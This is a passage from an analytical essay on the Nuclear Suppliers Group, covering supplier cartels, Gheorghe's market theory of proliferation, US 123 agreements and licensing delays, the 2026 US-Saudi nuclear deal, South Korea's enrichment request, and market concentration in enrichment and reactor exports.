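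Commercial interest could push a government toward or away from limits on supply, because firms that sold enriched fuel stood to gain from limits and firms that sold enrichment plants stood to lose. Two remarks from 1974 and 1975 show both pressures. Kissinger's advisers, listing reasons why France might cooperate, noted that new enrichment plants elsewhere would undermine France's investment in its own. That is close to the recipients' accusation, though it is an American guess about French motives. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that thought proliferation insoluble and wanted to keep selling.

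The resulting guidelines were modest. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* reported early in 1976 that the guidelines would not have prevented West Germany's sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil. When the US proposed a longer "regime of restraint" on such exports that June, the Germans were uneasy because of their Brazilian contract, according to *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* (1976). In April 1977 the UK and the Soviet Union jointly proposed requiring safeguards on a buyer's whole fuel cycle. Most delegations supported the proposal but France did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British record. A September 1977 telegram from the State Department (1977) shows that the lack of this requirement made the American government reluctant to publish the guidelines, until it became more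 worried about looking like part of a "secret cartel".

### Ribicoff's plan to share out the reactor market

The London guidelines restricted some goods, but exporters still competed for reactor orders. Ribicoff, who chaired the Senate's Committee on Government Operations, thought this competition was the underlying problem. American companies won customers by offering cheap, reliable reactor fuel. The French and Germans could not match that, so they offered enrichment and reprocessing plants along with their reactors. When the US asked them to stop selling the plants, it was therefore also asking them to give up their best selling point while it kept its own. Ribicoff wrote that unless the US accepted a smaller share of the market, the others would keep suspecting that its proposals were meant to sell American reactors.

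He proposed that the suppliers divide the reactor market among themselves. Giving each supplier a region would recall imperial spheres of influence and tie every buyer to one seller's technology. Dividing the market by reactor type and size would fail because only large reactors, of about 1,000 megawatts, were economical, so there was too little variety to share out. He preferred to guarantee each supplier minimum sales. Buyers would send their orders to the IAEA, stating the design and manufacturer they wanted, and the suppliers would divide the orders in batches, perhaps once or twice a year.

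Market shares would have been hard to negotiate. American firms had won 85% of reactor export orders through 1972 but only 42% over the next three years, according to *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. The US could claim about half the market based on its manufacturing capacity, but Ribicoff thought it would have to settle for less. Meanwhile, orders from American utilities had dropped from 36 reactors in 1973 to seven in 1975.

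In return, buyers would get cheap fuel from large, jointly owned plants and send their spent fuel to storage under IAEA control. A plant could withhold fuel only from a country that diverted material or exploded a nuclear device. The suppliers would also postpone their own reprocessing, because Ribicoff did not think developing countries would accept a ban that applied only to them.

He knew that he was describing a cartel. American courts treated agreements among competitors to divide a market as illegal in themselves, but he suggested that a treaty approved by the Senate would probably protect the companies. He expected Europeans to be less troubled. British, French and German companies had already arranged to divide reprocessing contracts among their plants through a joint firm, United Reprocessors, and the European Commission had approved. Developing countries might refuse to buy from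 a cartel, but he asked where else they would go if all the major suppliers belonged to it.

The American government never took up the plan. Ribicoff complained that it had no official support and that the State Department offered only to "explore carefully" whether the Europeans were competing unfairly. Ribicoff was prepared to cut off enriched uranium to France and West Germany if they refused to join. He calculated that each needed about 1.3 million SWU in 1976, while France could make at most 400,000 and West Germany had no comparable plant of its own. Elliott and Lodal had concluded the year before that civil nuclear exports gave the US little leverage over either country. Another obstacle was that Kissinger had promised not to isolate France.

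The White House was also at odds with Ribicoff's committee. A July 1976 memorandum to President Gerald Ford called the committee's bill to reorganise nuclear exports "unacceptable" and discussed how a rival committee of Congress could delay it. The dispute was about the bill, not market shares, but it cannot have helped the case for dividing the market. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, published in *Foreign Policy* that year, saw some sense in a cartel but expected strong political objections. The government also had an easier alternative. Ford's *Statement on Nuclear Policy* of October 1976 asked all exporters to avoid selling enrichment and reprocessing plants for at least three years, which did not require American firms to give up orders to competitors.

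### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Ribicoff treated the cartel as something suppliers had yet to build. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that the NSG was already a highly effective one. She asks whether governments can buy what they need once they have decided to seek the bomb, or to become "hedgers", which have the plants to make one at short notice. She does not try to explain why they want this.

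A buyer with several possible sellers can make them compete. Gheorghe illustrates this with the formula for combinations. If there are *n* sellers and the buyer asks *r* of them to bid, it can choose *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!) different groups of bidders. With four bidders at a time, ten sellers give 210 possible groups, while five sellers give only five. Even when a government negotiates with a single seller, that seller knows the government could go elsewhere.

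Sellers, who in her theory care most about market share, respond by making concessions. They lower the price, which leaves the buyer with more money for a military programme. They offer better equipment, such as a larger reactor, which produces more plutonium as well as more electricity. They also relax the conditions of use, because a supplier known for enforcing its rules will lose business to one that doesn't.

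Only the great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", are strong enough to interrupt this. They press exporters to form a cartel whose members refuse to supply enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lack them, and demand safeguards on a buyer's whole nuclear programme. Members can still compete to sell reactors, which do not by themselves give the owner usable weapon material. Such a cartel should work best under a single dominant power and worst under several, since each can block the others. With two, the outcome depends largely on how intense their rivalry is.

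Gheorghe divides the nuclear age accordingly, and counts every country that has built a bomb, whether or not the NPT recognises it.

| Period | Great powers | Countries gaining nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Seven |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Two |
| 1991–2014 | One | One, offset by South Africa giving its weapons up |

To compare these counts with the market, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and the number of countries seeking the bomb or hedging declined soon afterwards.

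The first row of the table makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it should. Gheorghe dates the nuclear market from the early 1950s, by which time the US, the Soviet Union and the UK had the bomb or were about to test one. Without those three, four countries gained nuclear weapons in the 22 years from 1953 to 1974, or one every five and a half years, compared with one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. That is still a slowdown, but one more country in the second period would have erased it, so the near standstill after 1991 is better evidence.

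### India, South Korea and Romania

India is her example of a buyer in an open market. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 just as the US was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviets could offer. India also let Britain know that other governments were interested, and obtained a British reactor design better than the French one. It got an American firm's help designing its reprocessing plant, in addition to the Canadian reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. India consistently refused international inspection of these imports and accepted only looser arrangements with each seller.

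South Korea began seeking nuclear technology in earnest after 1969, when President Richard Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The US persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the US threatened to stop financing the reactors it had sold South Korea and to end all nuclear trade with it. South Korea began to yield in January 1976. Its scientists later tried enrichment in a laboratory but could not make enough material for a bomb, and by 1981 the government had given up.

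This is a strong case for denying supply, but a weaker one for the NSG. Elliott and Lodal warned in September 1975 that the guidelines then under negotiation would let the French sale to South Korea go ahead. The US stopped the sale by privately pressing the buyer and two sellers. The London talks may still have helped. Elliott and Marcum credited them with making France and West Germany more alert to the danger, and reported that France had apparently decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology.

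Romania bargained well with nuclear suppliers for years. In 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a power reactor on condition that it return the spent fuel. Romania instead bought Canadian reactors, on terms so generous that the director general of the Canadian manufacturer asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 it bought shielded cells for handling spent fuel from a French company, which charged less than its American competitor and accepted lighter inspection. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract plutonium in the mid-1980s. After that Romania could not find suppliers for a larger plant, and it turned to a purely civil programme after its dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, fell in 1989.

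Gheorghe reads this history as evidence of the NSG's growing strength. But the French sale took place three years after the group began, and both the seller and the buyer were of the kinds it was supposed to restrain. The programme ended when the man who wanted it lost power, and that change of government would explain the ending about as well as a shortage of sellers.

She also describes the NSG as stricter than it is. She says that one member's opposition stops a transfer, and that the group banned enrichment and reprocessing sales after the Cold War. In practice, each government decides on its own licences, and under the guidelines members promised only restraint in those sales.

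Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* applies the article's three periods and mechanism to more countries. It counts at most ten nuclear-armed countries and more than thirty that have sought the bomb, whereas the article counted 24 that had sought it or hedged. The book presents China and Israel, along with India, as buyers that exploited the early competition, and adds Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that disciplined suppliers held back. Iraq is an awkward example because much of its secret programme relied on dual-use imports that no list covered before 1992. Like the article, the book warns that suppliers will find it harder to cooperate now that several great powers are rivals again.

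### What else could explain the slowdown

A simpler explanation is that exporters became more careful after India tested a bomb made with civil imports. This fits the timing better in some respects. By Gheorghe's own account, relations between the superpowers were improving in the late 1960s, yet France and West Germany were still selling the most dangerous plants in 1975. If superpower rivalry explained the limits on exports, the superpowers should have cooperated less on nuclear exports when it intensified again in the early 1980s, but they kept cooperating.

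Yet learning from India's test cannot be the whole explanation. The Under Secretaries Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing National Security Decision Memorandum 235* followed a presidential order to consider steps with other suppliers. That order dates from October 1973, seven months before the test, which made the work more urgent. A seller who refuses to supply a plant it has learned is dangerous also loses the contract if a rival has not learned this or does not care. India's test probably gave exporters the motive, while American and Soviet pressure made it safer for each of them to act on it. Gheorghe's figures cannot separate the effect of the test from that of the pressure, because her first period ends in the year of the test.

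R. Scott Kemp raised a more basic objection in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), arguing that nearly any country can now build a simple centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or the materials that export controls cover. A plant that uses such centrifuges is also hard to detect. Kemp drew on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on formerly secret American studies. If he is right, countries no longer need to buy what the cartel of suppliers restricts, and governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb.

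Supplier governments saw part of this problem from the beginning. George Vest, who led the American side in the London talks, told Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines could not prevent "indigenous" development. Ribicoff cited a study for Congress which estimated that a small country could build a simple reactor in about four years for about $13 million, and that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year. The country could freely buy all the parts except the uranium.

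Gheorghe replies in effect that working alone is expensive and inefficient, and that every country with the bomb has combined several routes. The record partly supports her. South Korea's laboratory effort failed, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all used foreign centrifuge technology despite controls, but Brazil developed its own centrifuges. Kemp's evidence therefore weakens the claim that sellers can prevent proliferation more than the claim that they can delay it. Delay is useful because it gives a government time to change its mind, as South Korea's did. But limits on supply cannot explain why Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have not built weapons, since all three have enrichment technology.

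### Where the defence agrees with the recipients

A critic of the NSG could accept much of what Gheorghe describes. She approvingly calls the group a cartel. She holds that competition gave buyers lower prices, better equipment and easier terms, which implies that restraint took some of this away. She also says that a cartel can reduce the number of suppliers, which is one of the five claims in the recipients' complaint. In the 1950s, she reports, the US expected a larger share of India's nuclear imports to help it both dominate the world market and limit proliferation. On that evidence, commercial and security motives often led to the same policy, so it is pointless to ask which motive was the real one.

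Suppliers and buyers disagree about who benefits from limits on supply. Kissinger told his staff in August 1974 that any new nuclear country would threaten fifty others before it threatened the US. A buyer that cannot buy a reprocessing plant may therefore still gain if its neighbour cannot have one either. This is the suppliers' best answer to the charge of selfishness, although it would persuade more people if the buyers had helped make the decision.

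The failure of Ribicoff's proposal also supports the suppliers' case. He offered them a cartel in the economist's sense, with reactor quotas, but the American government did not pursue it, even though its firms were losing ground. Exporters kept competing for reactor orders under the London guidelines. The suppliers did agree to limit exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and those with their own plants could expect to keep selling services to the countries they had refused.

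## The exporters' case that the rules cost them sales

American nuclear companies have also long objected to the conditions the US adds to the NSG's common guidelines, more than to the guidelines themselves. They believe these conditions send customers to Russia, France or South Korea. If they are right, American companies have lost sales under rules that the US did more than any other country to write.

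Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus (2012) made this case in *Nuclear Export Controls*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association. The three lawyers compared US export controls with those of Russia, France, South Korea and Japan, using foreign law as it stood in June 2011. All five countries controlled much the same goods, but they differed in what they required of the buyer's government and in how quickly they issued licences.

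### What a 123 agreement demands

An American company cannot ship a reactor, its main components or enriched uranium until the US has a 123 agreement with the buyer's country. The Atomic Energy Act lists nine conditions for such an agreement. The buyer must keep the goods under IAEA safeguards, protect them physically and never use them in a nuclear explosive. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also accept safeguards on all its other nuclear activities. If it tests a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement, the US can demand the goods back.

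The consent requirements cause exporters the most trouble. A buyer needs American approval before it transfers the goods to a third country, enriches American uranium or reprocesses the fuel. These requirements can apply even to fuel from another supplier. If a utility burns Russian fuel in an American reactor, the plutonium that forms in it falls under the buyer country's agreement with the United States, because American equipment produced it.

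The consent rules matter to countries new to nuclear power because few of them want to build an expensive permanent store for spent fuel. They expect to send it abroad, and under a 123 agreement the US government can refuse or delay its decision. Many also regard reprocessing as a sovereign right under Article IV of the NPT. Glasgow and his colleagues conclude that the rules make American companies "less desirable as suppliers".

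The agreement then goes to Congress for 90 days of review. It takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Several agreements have taken more than a decade to negotiate.

The "gold standard" goes further than Section 123, the law that gives the US a say over what a buyer does with American material. In a gold-standard agreement, the buyer makes a binding promise not to enrich or reprocess at all, whoever supplied the uranium. The United Arab Emirates made this promise in 2009, and a minute attached to its agreement lets it ask for new terms if the US treats another country in the Middle East more generously. Members of Congress now usually expect the additional protocol in addition to this promise.

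### How long a licence takes

The lawyers' findings on licensing and consent come out roughly as follows.

| Exporter | Time to process a licence | Agreement required by law before export | Consent to reprocessing in its agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | A year or more for a first reactor export; six months to well over a year for know-how | Yes | Consistently since 1978 |
| France | Nine months allowed | No | None found |
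| Russia | Between 15 and 90 days allowed | No | None found |
| South Korea | Between 15 and 90 days allowed | No | With the UAE, but not with Argentina or Japan |
| Japan | Between 15 and 90 days allowed | No | With most non-nuclear-weapon states |

The American delays had several causes. Four agencies shared the work: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors and fuel, the Department of Energy for know-how, and the Commerce and State departments for dual-use and military goods. Most of the other countries had a single licensing agency. At the Department of Energy, three people who also had other duties handled applications under Part 810, the regulation on nuclear know-how, and the Secretary of Energy had to sign each specific authorisation personally. Applicants could not file or track their requests online.

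Part 810 also covered more than its foreign counterparts, which controlled information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the NSG's lists. The Department of Energy had at times also controlled economic analyses of nuclear technology and advice on procurement. Only in the US could members of the public ask for a hearing on an export licence. Public objections caused most of the long delays of the 1970s and 1980s, when Westinghouse waited about three and a half years for permission to export a reactor to the Philippines.

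The comparison somewhat favours the other countries, because it sets the time American agencies actually took against the time foreign law allowed. The Russian, Japanese and South Korean limits could be extended, and the lawyers had no average for France. In Russia, Rosatom gives technical advice on export licences, including those for its own goods, which probably saves time but is not a good model for other countries. The figures also predate the Department of Energy's 2015 rewrite of Part 810.

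A reactor takes many years to build, so a few extra months of licensing should rarely decide who wins the order. The delay probably does more harm to firms selling advice, parts or maintenance, whose contracts are short. It also hurts a bidder who cannot tell the customer when approval will come.

### Why American reactor exports fell

By the mid-1970s American firms had lost half their share of the world's reactor export orders, and they never recovered it. Westinghouse's sale of four AP1000 reactors to China in 2007 was a rare success, and the last of the four did not start commercial operation until 2019.

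The timing suggests that licensing was not the main cause of the fall in the American share. Congress has required cooperation agreements since 1954, and Part 810 dates from 1956, so American firms dominated the market with both requirements in place. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act introduced the broad consent rights over reprocessing in 1978, after the American share had halved.

American firms did lose some orders before then because of US restraint. Brazil bought its first power reactor from Westinghouse, but in 1975 it turned to West Germany, which offered enrichment and reprocessing technology along with the reactors. The US would not match that offer. This is good evidence for the exporters, though it concerns a refusal to sell dangerous plants rather than the paperwork they usually complain about.

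A collapse in demand at home did more lasting damage. American utilities cut their reactor orders sharply in the mid-1970s and ordered none for about thirty years after 1978. French and South Korean builders kept their suppliers and crews busy with series of similar reactors at home, while American builders lost theirs. The two AP1000s that Westinghouse later built in Georgia came into service about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost, which foreign utilities would have noticed when comparing bids.

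Competitors also offered government financing, such as the Russian state loans that Rosatom can offer buyers. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, could not approve large loans between 2015 and 2019 because a dispute in Congress over the bank, unrelated to nonproliferation, left its board without enough members.

Suppliers with easier terms have not always done well, which suggests that strict terms are not the main handicap. Russia and South Korea have succeeded, but Japan, which issues licences quickly, has never exported a complete nuclear power plant. France did not require its consent for reprocessing in the agreements the lawyers read, yet Areva lost so much money that the government broke it up.

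In the UAE, an American-led bid lost even though American conditions had not put the customer off. The UAE accepted the strictest terms the US had ever asked for, and in December 2009 it chose a South Korean-led group over French and American-led bidders. The case is limited as evidence because the industry worries most about customers who refuse such terms.

### Lantis on competition between governments

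Jordan was such a customer. It has its own uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it, and its talks with the US around 2010 produced no agreement. Meanwhile, it signed an agreement with Russia in 2009, gave a South Korean group the contract for a research reactor in 2010, and was discussing a power reactor with Russian and French firms by 2012.

The political scientist Jeffrey Lantis studied why nuclear cooperation agreements multiplied in the 2000s, when many countries planned new reactors. His cases included Jordan and Vietnam. Earlier scholars had mostly given strategic reasons, such as helping an ally or opposing a common enemy. Lantis instead drew on research into how economic policies spread. Governments often act under what he calls "uncoordinated interdependence", in which each decides for itself but its choice changes what the others stand to gain. Japan or the US, for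 example, risks losing the Vietnamese market by waiting once Russia has an agreement there.

He found that economic competition shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategic aims did, and in several cases he found little or no strategic motive. Vietnam fits this pattern. Russia won the order for the country's first nuclear plant in February 2010, the US announced a preliminary cooperation arrangement the following month, and Japan pursued its own agreement soon after.

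Lantis also found, unexpectedly, that restraint on principle dampened the competition between some pairs of countries. His evidence supports the exporters' belief that governments compete for nuclear business through the terms they offer, but not the stronger belief that a supplier who holds out always gives way eventually. Case studies also cannot show how many reactor sales a stricter supplier lost.

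### The Saudi agreement

The US has since loosened its terms for Saudi Arabia, which had long insisted on keeping the option to enrich uranium. In November 2025 the two governments announced that they had finished negotiating. The White House described American companies as the kingdom's "partners of choice" for nuclear cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, noted at the time that the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had each asked for a gold-standard agreement. The administration told Congress the same month that the agreement would not meet that standard.

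Ministers signed the US-Saudi agreement in July 2026, for a term of 30 years. According to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026), the two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If so, the US might build and run the plant itself. This is a form of black-box transfer, in which the host country gets an enrichment plant on terms meant to stop it learning or copying the technology. If the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could reportedly go ahead after ten years, alone or with another partner. The association's FAQ on the deal mentions enrichment up to 20%, several times the level most reactors need.

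Saudi Arabia will not have to adopt the additional protocol. A separate safeguards agreement gives inspectors more access, but only at sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association (2026), in a brief urging senators to reject the deal, points out that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites or to centrifuge research that does not involve uranium.

These terms are hard to reconcile with the NSG's guidelines. Since 2011 the guidelines have required buyers of enrichment technology to have the additional protocol or a regional equivalent, a condition the US itself argued for. The association warns that if the US makes an exception for its friends, other suppliers may do the same for US adversaries. The US, the strictest supplier, would then have started the kind of undercutting that the suppliers met in London to prevent.

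The day after the signing, President Donald Trump made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel through the Abraham Accords. He also wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", in a post quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*. But in August the administration sent Congress the original text, which included the enrichment study and did not mention Israel.

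In early December 2026, two Democratic senators expected a vote within about a week on their resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans control until January. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the Arab Gulf States Institute expected the agreement to enter into force before the end of the month. Democrats won both houses in November, and the sponsors plan to seek further restrictions once their party takes control.

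Commercial pressure explains these concessions better than security does. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists exports and jobs first among the benefits and ties the deal to an executive order to promote American nuclear exports. The agreement calls for AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, which would benefit Westinghouse.

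Supporters argue on security grounds that a country with American reactors, and with Americans running any enrichment plant, is easier to watch than one that buys from Russia or China. This argument has some force, but it relies on the threat that the customer will go to a competitor, so it would justify easier terms for almost any buyer with money. Commercial interest isn't the whole explanation either, because a government that wanted only the sale would not have risked it by making a demand about Israel.

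The US may also have made the concessions without winning the order. A side letter reportedly lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies that offer better terms, and the Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than those of Rosatom or KEPCO. If the association is right, the main obstacle to the sale was price, and easier export conditions will not have removed it.

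### South Korea's request to enrich and reprocess

South Korea, which already runs and exports reactors, wants permission to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel. Its 123 agreement with the United States requires American consent before it does either with material the agreement covers. Ellen Kim (2026) writes in an analysis for the Korea Economic Institute that the South Korean government sought that consent in advance when negotiating the 2015 agreement, but did not get it.

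Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed at a summit in October 2025 to widen South Korea's rights. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began only on 2 June 2026 (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula defense*). The South Korean news agency Newspim reported that by July the discussions on enrichment and reprocessing were moving far more slowly than expected.

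Commercial demands then became mixed up with them. Kim Seon-min (2026) reported on the South Korean news site Newsway in September that a $200 billion memorandum on South Korean investment in the US had stalled, partly over nuclear projects. The two sides disagreed about whether to use Westinghouse's AP1000 or South Korea's own APR1400. They also disagreed about pyroprocessing, a molten-salt method of reprocessing, which the American side wanted to link to the investment.

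In June, South Korea's association of nuclear exporters hired an American lobbying firm for $165,000, according to US disclosure filings reviewed by Kim Tae-wook (2026) in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. Little had changed by November, when Newspim reported expectations that the Democrats' victory would make the permissions harder to obtain. Meanwhile, an American official had told reporters in Seoul that South Korean companies were "almost mandatory" partners in new reactor projects and that the 123 agreement did not keep them out (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). The official's assurance answers a complaint about building reactors, but it gives South Korea no say over its fuel.

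The Saudi deal made the delay look worse. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) compared how the two countries were treated, and the facts give its complaint some support. South Korea has an additional protocol in force and decades of experience with reactors, while Saudi Arabia has neither. The difference in treatment might suggest that the US will discuss enrichment with a customer for Westinghouse's reactors but not with a competitor.

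The difference is smaller than it looks, since Saudi Arabia has so far obtained only a study and South Korea only a promise from the president. The US was also wary of South Korea long before South Korea exported reactors. In the 1970s it stopped South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant because South Korea was seeking the bomb. Security probably explains the refusal in 2015, and the summit promise was part of a wider bargain over defence and investment. But the argument over whose reactors to build is plainly commercial, and it has made a decision about weapon-usable technology partly commercial too.

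### What the exporters' complaint means for the buyers'

Recipients say the rules protect the sellers, while American sellers say they lose business because of the rules. Both complaints can be true, because Westinghouse compares itself with Rosatom and KEPCO, which can sell on easier terms, while recipients compare all the existing suppliers with countries that might have become suppliers.

A gold-standard promise shows how both can be right. If a country refuses to make one and buys Russian reactors instead, an American company loses the order. If the country agrees, it will never sell enrichment. As long as it runs reactors that need enriched fuel, it will also have to buy enrichment from someone else, most likely Urenco, Orano or Rosatom, none of which is American. The US reactor industry therefore bears much of the commercial cost of American strictness, while European and Russian enrichment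 companies avoid a possible competitor.

This weakens one version of the recipients' complaint, that Washington writes the rules to enrich its own firms. A government with that aim would be unlikely to have kept conditions that its reactor builders had opposed for decades. It does not weaken the claim that the rules leave fewer sellers, which depends on whether countries such as the UAE would ever have built a plant able to compete.

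The Saudi negotiations also show that barriers to new sellers can fall when existing sellers compete hard enough. In the 1970s the US asked France and West Germany to stop offering enrichment and reprocessing plants to win reactor orders. The US is now considering an enrichment plant for Saudi Arabia, which may buy American reactors. Saudi Arabia could bargain for this because it has tens of billions of dollars to spend and several governments want the contract. A poorer country that wants one small reactor lacks that leverage and will probably have to take the standard terms.

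## Whether the rules or the costs explain why sellers are few

Recipients are right that there are few sellers, but the market might look much the same without the nonproliferation rules. An enrichment plant costs billions of dollars, and a reactor order can ruin the company that wins it.

### Four companies enrich nearly all the uranium

In 2023 the World Nuclear Association projected the following capacities for 2025.

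| Company | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | 27.1 | 43.1% | 1,856 |
| Urenco | 17.9 | 28.5% | 810 |
| CNNC | 10.0 | 15.9% | 253 |
| Orano | 7.5 | 11.9% | 142 |
| Others | 0.4 | 0.6% | under 1 |
| Total | 62.9 | 100% | about 3,060 |

The last column adds up to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of market concentration. A market with a single seller has an index of 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers has an index of 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Urenco's actual capacity at the end of 2025 was 17.2 million SWU, according to POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, but using that figure changes the index by less than ten points.

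Which companies count as sellers matters more. CNNC is only now seeking customers abroad, and Macdonald (2021), in *More than We Need*, saw no sign that it wanted to export. Without CNNC, Rosatom has just over half the market and the index rises to about 3,970. But Macdonald also estimated that Rosatom used 5 to 6 million SWU of its capacity to re-enrich waste from earlier enrichment, which leaves less for customers. Subtracting that capacity and including CNNC gives an index of about 2,860.

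Actual purchases are also concentrated among a few sellers. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that 26% of the enrichment American utilities bought in 2025 came from Russia, 23% from the US, 18% from France, 14% from the UK and 8% from the Netherlands. Urenco runs the British and Dutch plants and the only commercial plant in the US, so it probably supplied about 45%. That puts the index for American purchases at 3,000 or more.

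### One company builds most exported reactors

Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94% of the reactors on which construction began in the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). This share is a poor measure of exports, because most of these reactors are in China. China had nine of the ten construction starts that the IEA counted in 2025.

*Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge* (Green, 2026) cites another count, from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the count is easy to check. Of 66 reactors under construction in January 2026, 50 were in nuclear-weapon states, and companies controlled by those states were building another 13 elsewhere. China had 36 of the 50, Russia six and the UK two, so the other six must be in India, which the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state.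 Four of those six are Russian-designed units at Kudankulam, so only the other two drop out under the treaty's definition. That reduces the total from 63 to 61 of 66 (92%).

Estimates of Rosatom's foreign business differ for similar reasons. CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia's Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026) counts 20 units under active construction in seven countries, as does Nikitin and Gorchakov's *Rosatom 2025* (2026), a report for the environmental organisation Bellona. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives 22 in the same countries because it counts units covered by signed agreements at the end of 2025, including some for which builders had not yet poured concrete. Green's figure of 13 is lower because he, unlike the others, includes Rosatom's Chinese and Indian projects among the 50.

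Rosatom says it has nearly 90% of the export market. OSW disputes this because 60 to 70 reactors are under construction worldwide, but that total includes reactors that countries are building for themselves. According to Green, only Russia, China and France are building abroad. Early in 2026, Russia had 20 units, France had two in the UK and China had one in Pakistan. That gave Rosatom 87% of exported units and put the concentration index for reactor exports at about 7,700. OSW's better objection is that Chinese companies did about 75% of the work on the Russian reactors built in China a decade ago. Even without the four units it is building in China, Rosatom's share is 84%.

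Reactor exports are therefore much more concentrated than enrichment, although the suppliers' restraint applies to enrichment plants and not to reactors. If the rules were the main reason sellers are few, reactor buyers should have more sellers to choose from than enrichment buyers do.

OSW attributes Rosatom's lead to its range of services and its state loans. At Rooppur in Bangladesh, the loans cover 90% of a $12.65 billion plant. At Akkuyu in Turkey, Rosatom owns the plant outright, will run it and expects to recover its $24–25 billion by selling the electricity. Western companies usually need the host country to share the cost.

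The count of units under construction also exaggerates the lead, because it reflects contracts signed about ten years ago. Kazakhstan had offers from Rosatom, CNNC, EDF and KHNP when it chose builders in 2025, according to CSIS. It gave Rosatom the first plant and CNNC the next two projects. A buyer that can pay still has a choice, although three of those four companies belong to the governments of nuclear-weapon states.

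### How the American monopoly ended

In the early 1970s Western utilities had only one large supplier of uranium enrichment, the US Atomic Energy Commission. The GAO told Congress in early 1975 that the US was the only country exporting enrichment on a large scale, though the Soviet Union had begun offering slightly lower prices and easier terms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for exports to Western countries must have been close to 10,000, the value for a market with a single seller.

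The commission charged $42.10 per SWU for enrichment at its three plants, all built for the weapons programme. The plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and takes about fifty times as much electricity per SWU as a modern centrifuge.

In 1973 the commission told customers to order eight years ahead, for at least ten years of supply. European utilities held back at first because they hoped to buy from Urenco or from Eurodif, a French-led consortium planning a large diffusion plant. But in the last weeks before the 30 June 1974 deadline, Western European requests jumped from an expected seven to 33. The GAO could not fully explain the rush, but it pointed to the oil crisis and doubts about whether the two European ventures would be ready on time.

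By then the commission had contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactors and requests for 91,000 more, but the American plants could fuel at most 320,000. It suspended signing new contracts on 9 June. In August it gave firm contracts to 33 of the waiting foreign requests and conditional contracts to 45 others. The conditional contracts depended on American regulators approving plutonium as reactor fuel. The commission then stopped taking long-term orders, or "closed the order book," as an American official later recalled in a transcript held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

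The GAO's figures show an ordinary shortage of capacity, which explains the suspension better than India's nuclear test three weeks earlier does. The government exempted only Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. It probably would not have exempted those three if its main concern had been the spread of nuclear weapons.

The administration expected private companies to build the next plant, but none had committed to the cost of about $3 billion. Late in 1974 the U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* warned that this "contracting gap" was pushing customers to buy elsewhere or build their own plants. The study group was concerned about both lost exports and safeguards. A utility that bought American fuel had to accept American conditions even if its reactor came from another country, so each lost customer would also weaken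 American control.

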